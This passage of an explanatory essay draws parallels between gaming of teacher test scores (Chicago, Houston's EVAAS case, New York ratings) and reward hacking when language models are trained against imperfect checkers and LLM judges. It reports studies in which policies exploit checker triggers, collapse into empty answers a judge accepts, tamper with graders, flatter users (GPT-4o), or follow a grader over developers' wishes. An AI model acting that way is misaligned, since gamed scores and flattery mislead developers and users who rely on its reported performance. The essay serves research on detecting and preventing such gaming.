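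Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced gaming, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and the policy reached no higher true quality at a given distance from its starting point. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

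### Planting one error at a time

The reward models in that study had many errors at once, so it could not show which ones did the damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one error at a time. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each. Both models began with about 20 percent of their answers correct. Their accuracy on new sums at the end was:

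| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

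A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers did little harm, but one that accepted every answer containing a particular programming word almost destroyed the model's ability, because the models wrote code without running it and then gave an arbitrary number. Accepting every answer that contained a polite word had a different effect because the models still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly.

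Training stalled with the polite word because almost every answer eventually earned full marks, which left no differences in reward to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues used the *conditional advantage* of a trigger to predict these outcomes. It is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under the perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They trained OLMo with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, one at a time. Four examples show the pattern:

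| Share of answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers caused a collapse. A rarer phrase, also associated with bad answers, did almost no harm because the model learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases associated with good answers became more common as good answers did, and training stalled.

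The average error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the result. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. It made fewer errors than the checker that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The programming word also stopped being harmful when it worked only half the time. A simple calculation suggests why. If answers with the trigger are nearly always wrong and the checker accepts them with probability $p$, their average reward is $p$. The average reward of honest answers is the policy's accuracy $a$, so the trigger pays better only while

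$$p > a$$

At $p = 1$, the trigger always earns more reward than honest answers. At 0.5, it loses its advantage once half the honest answers are correct, and these models could learn to do much better than that. At 0.8, Qwen headed towards collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. This fits the calculation, although the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

Training on arithmetic with planted errors is much simpler than most training, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

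### Collapse against a judge

Policies also find errors that nobody planted. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems with a language-model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. In five of ten runs, the policy collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. It settled on these empty answers within about 170 steps. In another study, 94 percent of a policy's outputs became a generic opening phrase with no solution.

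A second test can measure this kind of inflation, as NAEP does for schools. Researchers trained a policy against a reward model that grades each step of a solution separately. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing should not make a solution less correct, so that part of the gain depended on wording.

Checkers for programs have similar weaknesses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* discusses an audit by Rajan, which found that the checkers for 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks it examined in two widely used collections accepted a wrong repair. Pass rates across 134 public model submissions were inflated on those tasks. The audit could not establish whether the models had learned to exploit the weak checkers.

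The best-known case in a released product was GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on April 25, 2025, but users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

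Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. Users' approval counted in both the new reward and the trial, so the trial was unlikely to catch answers that won approval through flattery.

### Why an evaluator gets worse during training

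An evaluator's error rate can rise even if nobody changes the evaluator. Suppose 20 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 79 percent are wrong and rejected, and 1 percent are wrong but contain something the checker mistakenly accepts. Training makes every kind of accepted answer more likely relative to rejected ones:

| Increase in the odds of accepted answers | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | False-positive rate |
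|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 79% | 1% |
| 10 times | 69% | 3.5% | 27% | 11% |
| 100 times | 92% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 56% |

The false-positive rate rises from 1 to 56 percent because training removes the wrong answers that the checker can detect. The policy in this example still improves because correct answers become more common just as fast as the exploit does. The result is worse if the same exploit works on every question, because the policy can learn it from all of them, while each correct answer may require different knowledge.

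This effect may help explain why the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent under the weak medical judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested. A policy actually meets the easiest criteria early on, so later gains are more likely to come from criteria that only appear to be met.

Gaming is more direct when a policy's own answers determine the reward. In majority-vote training, the policy answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

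For example, suppose 10 percent of the answers to a hard question give the same wrong number, 5 percent are correct, and 85 percent are scattered among many wrong numbers. The majority answer is wrong, but 85 percent of the rewards are right, because the scattered answers are wrong and get no reward. Training then makes the majority answer more common. Once it accounts for 80 percent of answers, at most 20 percent of the rewards are right.

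### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some errors in a reward have almost no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which outputs become more probable during training and classified errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. In the simplest version of their model, the raw score $z(y)$ that a policy converts into the probability of output $y$ changes at the rate

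$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. If a bad output gets the wrong reward but that reward is still below average, the error is usually benign, since training makes the output rarer anyway. An error on a very improbable output is also benign, because the small $\pi(y)$ multiplies its effect. However, the probability that counts as small enough in the proof shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

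An error can help training by underrating a mediocre output. Suppose a policy gives the best output 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent and bad ones the rest, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre output's raw score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37, and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014. The policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre output and can get stuck there. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output's raw score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time.

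They found the same effect when a language model had to follow two instructions at once. If the model was much more likely to follow one of them at the start, giving half a point for each could make it learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the model began with similar chances of following each, either scheme tended to work well. Coaching attracts teachers for a similar reason, since drilling raises scores quickly and moderately, while deeper understanding takes longer.

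The theory has been only modestly useful for choosing reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tested a version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. This measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

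### Learning to please the grader

The policies in the arithmetic experiments learned a trick specific to one checker. A policy might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

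*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a possible reason, using a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. With the same amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward helps in all of them, while a trick that fools one checker helps only where that checker is used. Neither this prediction nor the o3 result, which comes from a single training run, shows how common reward seeking is in released models. Together they suggest that varying the tasks could encourage a broader form of gaming, even though it makes narrow tricks less useful.

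### What holds teachers and policies back

A teacher considering cheating has to weigh the benefit against the effort, the guilt and the risk of punishment. The Chicago data fit this account. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. It was about 50 percent more likely where teachers gave the test to their own students. When the share of students whose scores counted rose by 10 percentage points, cheating became about 20 percent more likely.

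A policy has no such deterrents unless the developer builds them into the reward. The main limit on its gaming is whether it ever produces the trigger. In a training run like those of Egashira and colleagues, with 128,000 sampled answers, a trigger that occurs in one answer in 100,000 has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once. If it occurs in one in a million, the chance is 12 percent. One appearance may also be too few for the policy to learn from. In one of their experiments, a model that had already learned to follow instructions never produced the programming word, and the faulty checker did it no harm.

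Chance and the choice of model greatly affect whether a policy games its score. Gupta and Joshi report that, of eight biases planted in judges, policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies can also learn exploits from other models. In another study, researchers trained six models on examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

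Gaming is more attractive in both fields when honest success is hard. Chicago's reforms increased cheating in low-scoring classes but not in high-scoring ones. When researchers gave policies access to the program that graded them, some tried to tamper with it, failed, went back to honest attempts and later succeeded. This happened most readily when honest answers rarely earned a reward.

Teachers can work out how to cheat without trying it first, which simple policies cannot do. The o3 results suggest that this difference may be shrinking, because a policy that reasons about what its grader rewards does not have to find every exploit by accident.

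### Making the score harder to game

Barlevy and Neal start from the premise that to compare results from year to year, a state has to repeat some questions and keep the format similar, which makes the test predictable and easy to coach for. In *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, Neal (2011) recommends using one test to decide pay, with content and format that change, and a separate test without stakes to track what students learn.

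Their scheme, pay for percentile, uses only ranks, so it does not need comparable scores. The state places each student in a group with students elsewhere who started the year at the same level and in similar classes. At the end of the year, they all take a completely new test. A student who does better than 80 percent of the group earns the teacher 0.8 points, and the teacher's bonus is proportional to the total. A class of three students with ranks of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 earns 1.5 points, which is average. Since the ranks do not depend on the test's scale, the test does not have to repeat questions from earlier years.

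GRPO also compares similar cases, in this case answers to the same prompt, but it normally uses the reward values themselves, so one hugely inflated reward can dominate the group. With ranks, an inflated score can at most move an answer to the top.

In western China, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools to different bonus schemes. Pay for percentile worked better than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and it helped students across the class. *Pay by Design*, another report on the trial, reports an average gain from pay for percentile of 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations. The trial compared ways of turning scores into pay, so it supports using ranks but does not show that constantly changing the tests prevents coaching.

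Few school systems have tried to redesign their tests in this way. Koretz wrote in 2020 that such proposals "have not affected practice" (quoted in Nonpartisan Education Review). A less radical idea is to hide unfamiliar questions in the ordinary test. If students improve much more on the predictable questions than on the unfamiliar ones, their school has probably been coaching. *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability*, from the Institute of Education Sciences, describes a project to develop these self-monitoring tests.

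AI developers can change a test much more easily. On one set of logic puzzles, models had learned to list the right answer for each case without finding the general rule. Gupta and Joshi found that a checker that also tried the models' solutions on equivalent versions of the puzzles kept the reward close to true performance. In another study, closing loopholes in automatic graders cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the rate of honest success.

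New tests do not stop a teacher from changing students' answer sheets, and Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does not address outright cheating. Jacob and Levitt recommend preventing it with safeguards like those used for college entrance exams, and they expect these safeguards to be fairly cheap. Developers can likewise block the model they are training from accessing the program that grades it. They can also penalize answers that show signs of cheating. In one experiment, researchers identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied tampering, then reduced the reward for answers that showed this pattern. The share of answers that tampered with the grader fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, but the share of programming problems the model solved rose only from 1.2 to 12 percent.

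Another approach is to retrain the evaluator on the exploits that policies discover. Gao and colleagues calculated what might happen if developers replaced the reward model $k$ times during training, using fresh human feedback each time. If every new reward model is as good as the first and the distances simply add up, the true score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This equals $k$ separate runs of length $d/k$, each with its own gain, so four rounds that each stop at the peak would achieve four times the improvement of one. The assumptions are optimistic, since later improvements are probably harder to find and harder for people to judge.

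Retraining has worked well on the judge that accepted empty answers. Researchers searched for short texts that fooled it and trained it to reject them. The average number of false positives during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses seen earlier on two sets of problems did not recur. But when they searched again, they found new texts that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

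## Cut-offs, rankings and the chance to check a score

The harm an error does depends partly on the rule that turns a score into a decision. If a district pays teachers in proportion to their scores, an error of a hundredth of a point barely changes a teacher's pay. If the district dismisses everyone below a line, the same error can get a teacher dismissed, but only one whose score is very close to the line. The harm also depends on whether anyone can find and correct the error.

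### Houston's five bands

Houston's school district began rating teachers with SAS's value-added system, EVAAS, in 2011–12. The union sued in 2014, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out how the ratings worked. Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30 percent by 2014–15. Each teacher's EVAAS score, divided by its standard error, gave an index with four cut-offs:

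| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Dividing by the standard error makes it unlikely that chance alone will put an average teacher in the lowest band. The probability is only about 2 percent if the standard error is right and the errors are normal. But the index measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher differs from the average, not how large the difference is. In the invented district from the discussion of chance error, a one-year score has a standard error of 0.14, so a teacher who scores 0.20 below average has an index of −1.4. If the teacher's average score is still −0.20 after three years, the index falls to −2.4 and the rating drops a band, although the results are the same.

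Systematic error also grows in the index. Underrating a teacher by 0.05 every year lowers the index by 0.35 after one year and by one point, the width of a band, after eight years.

Jesse Rothstein, an expert witness for the teachers, pointed out that indexes of −2.01 and −1.99 do not differ meaningfully but lead to different ratings. In the invented district, that gap equals 0.003 standard deviations of student scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, one student in a class of 25 could close it by scoring 0.7 points higher.

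In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its ineffective teachers, defined as those in the lowest band, with an index of −2 or lower, and it judged principals on progress towards that goal. The share who left stayed far below the 85 percent this required, at 20.3 percent in the first year and 25.0 percent in the third. The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that an officer could freely disregard the number the school board used to define ineffective teaching.

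### Scores that nobody could reproduce

SAS kept its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district admitted it did not verify or audit the scores it received. Rothstein could not reproduce the scores even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Even a known mistake was hard to correct, a problem the court called "house-of-cards fragility". The district told teachers that fixing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report.

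The ruling gives no figure for how much the other scores might move. The effect is small if the scores are linked only by a shared average. In a district of 1,000 teachers, raising one teacher's score by 0.5 standard deviations moves the average by 0.0005 and everyone else's index by about 0.004, which matters only to a teacher almost exactly at a cut-off. A mistake about who taught which students is more serious, because correcting it moves results from one teacher to another. In either case, teachers need data on everyone else's scores to verify their own.

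The Houston court relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough to make their hearings fair. The Houston court reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to test their own scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its secret formula. It held that if a district cannot base dismissals on a secret formula and still give teachers due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

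The court used "accurate score" to mean one that SAS had calculated correctly from the right data. It considered separately whether EVAAS measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that question.

### A blunt tool can be lawful

The district had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The court refused it on the claim of procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest a dismissal, so that claim went forward. The court ruled for the district on everything else, including claims that the system was irrational, that it was too vague, and that it violated equal protection. The equal protection claim rested partly on an allegation that supervisors had to bring observation ratings into line with EVAAS.

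To show the system was irrational, the teachers had to prove it had no reasonable connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. That is very hard to prove, and Rothstein had agreed under questioning that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

Other courts had already rejected similar claims. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Florida's value-added model could be a rational way to improve teaching even if it was a poor one. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a Tennessee court gave examples of measures that would be irrational, such as rating teachers by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. In both cases, the state did not test the teachers' own subjects or students, so their scores had even less to do with their work than the Houston teachers' scores did.

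Another Tennessee court heard *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), a case brought by teachers who had missed out on bonuses. The court reasoned that a civil trial needs only 51 percent confidence, so ratings at a 68 percent confidence level must be rational. This comparison is statistically unsound because a confidence level is not the probability that a rating is right. A 68 percent level puts the cut-offs one standard error above and below average, and 32 percent of exactly average teachers would fall outside them by chance. The court's conclusion can still stand, since the law requires only a reasonable connection.

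The Houston court could therefore accept the scores as a rational basis for policy and still protect each teacher's chance to contest their own score.

The case was settled without a trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In *Federal Suit Settlement*, the American Federation of Teachers called the agreement a huge victory, but by the union's own account the ban applies only as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores, so a value-added model that they could check would be allowed.

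### New York City's percentiles

New York City gave its teachers percentile ranks, each with a range around it. The first full set of reports went to more than 12,000 teachers in 2009. The reports were for professional development only, because state law then barred using test scores in tenure decisions. In February 2012, after a ruling by the state's highest court, the city publicly released ratings for 18,000 teachers, as Teachers College's *Debating the Use of Test Scores to Evaluate Teachers* describes.

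The city's sample report was for a fictional eighth-grade mathematics teacher at the 43rd percentile. With one year of data, the 95 percent range ran from the 15th percentile to the 71st, so the teacher could have been "below average" or "average" on the city's scale. Four years of data put the same teacher at the 56th percentile, with a range from the 32nd to the 80th. Such wide ranges were fairly typical. In the real reports for 2008–09, the average range for mathematics was 61 percentile points wide with one year of data and 34 with up to three. For English, the widths were 66 and 44.

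Percentiles exaggerate small differences in the middle of the scale, where most teachers are. In the invented district, adding 0.05 to a one-year score moves an average teacher from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but moves a teacher near the bottom up by less than two percentile points.

Half of the city's mathematics teachers had ranges that overlapped with those of at least 60 percent of their colleagues in the same grade. That figure somewhat understates how well the scores distinguished teachers, because some teachers with overlapping ranges could still be told apart. Two equally precise scores must be 3.9 standard errors apart before their 95 percent ranges stop overlapping, but a direct test of the difference needs a gap of only 2.8.

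### One wrong verdict in a group of four

GRPO, the training method that compares answers to the same prompt, makes each answer's credit depend on the verdicts on the others. Suppose a policy writes four answers and only A is correct. The table shows what happens if the checker also accepts B by mistake:

| Answer | Right verdict | Advantage | Verdict with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
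| A (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The checker scored A, C and D correctly both times, but A still loses 42 percent of its credit, and training pushes against C and D 73 percent harder. If the checker had instead rejected A, every advantage would have been zero.

Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant described by Gupta and Joshi that does not divide by the standard deviation. The mistake in one answer's score still affects the other answers' advantages, because it raises the group's average. A's advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and C's and D's fall from −0.25 to −0.50.

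A single error changes the other scores less in a larger group, as in a large school district. With 64 answers, 16 of them correct, one false positive lowers the advantage of each correct answer only from 1.73 to 1.66. Recalculating is also much easier than in Houston, since a developer who has kept the verdicts can correct one and recalculate the advantages immediately. But by then the policy has usually trained on the old ones.

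### Leaderboards without intervals

Public leaderboards rank AI models by their average scores, usually without showing how uncertain the ranks are. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, calculate a range of ranks for each model by comparing every pair of models. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if 15 models are ranked, one with three significantly better models and nine significantly worse ones could be anywhere from fourth to sixth.

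The study compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when each of the 570,000 combinations of question and wording counted as a separate observation. When the 57 subjects were treated as a sample of the subjects a model might face, any of three models could have ranked fourth. Each model's average score was the same in both analyses. The first analysis supports conclusions only about those particular questions and prompts, so a user choosing a model for a new subject needs the second.

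With enough questions, even trivial differences can also be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest deciding in advance how large a lead would matter in practice, such as 2 percentage points, and testing whether the actual lead is larger than that.

The accuracy of the intervals also depends on how they are calculated. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards on which some models were truly tied. Intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data, contained the true ranks 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for intervals from pairwise tests.

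Hard mathematics contests have few questions, so ties are common. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ranked models on four contests using 80 attempts at each question and let models with overlapping intervals share a rank. This gave at most 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and up to 14 on two of the other contests. As with New York's teachers, requiring that intervals not overlap is a stricter test than necessary. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the interval for the difference between two models instead, and leaves their order unresolved if that interval includes zero.

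### When the judge changes

A leaderboard or pass mark that relies on a language-model judge can also shift when the judge changes. Developers often rent the judge from another company and know it only by name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can change how it delivers the model, or replace the model entirely, without involving the customer in the decision. Researchers who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 found large differences between the two months in how each model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, though nobody had disclosed when or how the models had changed.

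In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced each of three open-weight judges with its successor and checked which of a fixed set of research proposals stayed in the top 30 percent. Between 37 and 59 percent of the selected proposals changed, compared with an average of 70 percent if the selection were made at random both times. Some of the turnover was ordinary variation between runs of a judge, but the worst case was a breakdown in which the new version of Mistral-Small gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, while still writing a specific comment on each.

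The remedy depends on what has changed. If a new judge is simply more lenient by the same amount for every proposal, the developer can adjust for that. If it ranks proposals differently, no adjustment will recover the old ranking, and the developer has to score the old proposals again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls to find out which case applies before the new judge scores anything important. Two of the three newer judges were more lenient on average, although developers often assume that newer judges are reliably harsher.

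Pass-fail decisions are especially sensitive to a judge's severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their marks had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points. The correlations don't show this difference, because taking 200 points off every essay leaves a correlation unchanged. In the worst case, 56 percent of essays were wrongly failed at a cut-off. Adjusting the judge with a sample of human-marked essays reduced this to 10 percent.

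All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by up to 133 points, and four also changed agreement with people. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same, which would have hidden the shift in severity from anyone tracking agreement alone. The provider withdrew one of the judges partway through the study.

Having the judge re-mark a fixed set of human-marked examples can show whether a change in scores comes from the work or the judge. If scores on new work fall but the judge marks the old examples as before, the work has probably changed. If the marks on the old examples also move, the judge has changed, because the examples are the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) builds a continuous monitor on this principle. In Sunkavalli's data, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest change required about 100.

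### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Few researchers check their judges in this way. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed papers on uncertainty in generated text and found 61 that used an automated judge of correctness. Only 14 of them validated the judge against human judgments.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what a developer can do with such a check. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge approves 60 percent of its answers. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the judge approves 84 percent. The raw pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With $\hat p$ as the raw pass rate, $q_1$ as the share of correct answers accepted and $q_0$ as the share of wrong answers rejected, the corrected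 accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is $J$, which also sets the speed of learning from a noisy checker, and here it is 0.6.

Suppose the developer requires 65 percent accuracy for release, and the judge approves 66 percent of 1,000 answers. That score is above the cut-off, but the model's corrected accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6, or 60 percent. If the developer estimated the judge's error rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers labelled by people, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so the developer can't tell whether the model meets the standard. The ordinary interval, which ignores the judge's errors, would run only from 63 to 69 percent. Testing more answers would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

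The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the model under test as on the labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this when comparing two models. Suppose both models are 60 percent accurate, but the second writes more persuasive wrong answers. The judge rejects 60 percent of these, compared with 70 percent of the first model's wrong answers, and so approves 70 percent of the second model's answers overall. A correction that uses the first model's error rates estimates the second model's accuracy at 67 percent, a false lead of 7 points. The paper recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval.

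A corrected number is also hard to trust without the records behind it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which answer was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the original replies nor a record of these failures. Yang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the debate, and they recommend keeping the raw outputs, every intermediate verdict and a note of each reply the program failed to read.

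### A reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi found that studies of training with automatic checkers rarely describe the checker well enough for others to reproduce its errors. The same training method can get different results in different papers because they use different graders. In October 2026 they proposed that studies report the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers; how much it judges at once; and, separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
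| Checker errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or $J$ with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool model-based checkers; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | True reward beside the training reward; the best and final versions of the policy; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
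| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs that reward random answers or formatting alone; tests newer than the model and a check for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the rewards are right, as well as how often the policy's own labels are |
| Data | Audited reference answers; examples from other models filtered by true reward; released verdicts and code |

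The second row is probably the most useful and the most expensive, because each new measurement during training needs fresh labels. The protocol is a recommendation drawn from past studies, and nobody has yet shown how much it improves results.

### Who needs to be able to check

Houston's teachers had a constitutional claim because they had a property interest in their jobs. Each teacher needed a way to contest her own score, however accurate the others were, because an audit of 200 other teachers would not have shown whether hers was right. A policy has no property interest, so developers should be able to check its evaluator for a different reason, to find errors before they affect training or a release decision. They can do much of this by auditing a sample of verdicts and deliberately searching for answers that fool the evaluator.

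Being able to reproduce a score is also less useful to a developer than it would have been to the teachers, who could have used it to catch a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. A rule-based checker that accepts a wrong answer will usually accept it on every run, so a developer also needs an independent judgement of the answer.

The legal argument does apply when an AI evaluator scores people. If the evaluator is too harsh and wrongly fails a student, that student is in much the same position as a Houston teacher and needs a way to contest that mark.

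## Combining measures and keeping one of them independent

A second measure can reveal an error in the first, and averaging the two can reduce it, provided they don't share the error. Suppose two observers rate a teacher's lesson. If one happens to be harsh and the other generous, their average is likely to be closer to the truth than a single rating. But averaging won't remove the bias against a teacher with a noisy class if both observers dislike noisy classrooms.

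### How many opinions a panel is worth

Let each of $k$ measures have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding measures shrinks the second term, which comes from errors that each measure makes separately. It does nothing to the first term, which comes from errors they share. With independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$, so the panel is worth

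$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent measures. If $\rho$ is 0.4, no panel of any size is worth more than 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent measures. Three measures with a correlation of only 0.1 are already worth that much.

Kohli (2026) applied this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine language-model judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If nine judges are worth two votes and all pairs are equally correlated, then $1 + 8\rho = 4.5$, so $\rho$ is about 0.44. Kohli measured that average correlation when the judges picked the better of two answers. When they decided whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes.

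Kohli also simulated how often a majority of the nine would be right if each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently, allowing for the difficulty of the questions:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, different sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
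| Which explanation is likelier? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did no better than its best member, although a developer needs correct answers to identify that member. Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they appeared. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent.

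Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Pairs from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had an error correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of the shared error comes from ambiguous sentences, where many of the 100 human labellers disagreed with the majority answer that was treated as correct. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Samples of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Newer models may differ from the nine Kohli tested.

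### Three measures of teaching

School districts can combine measures that come from different sources. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, whose lottery of class lists tested value-added scores for bias, also compared ways of combining gains on state tests, classroom observations and student surveys. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) gives these results for middle school English:

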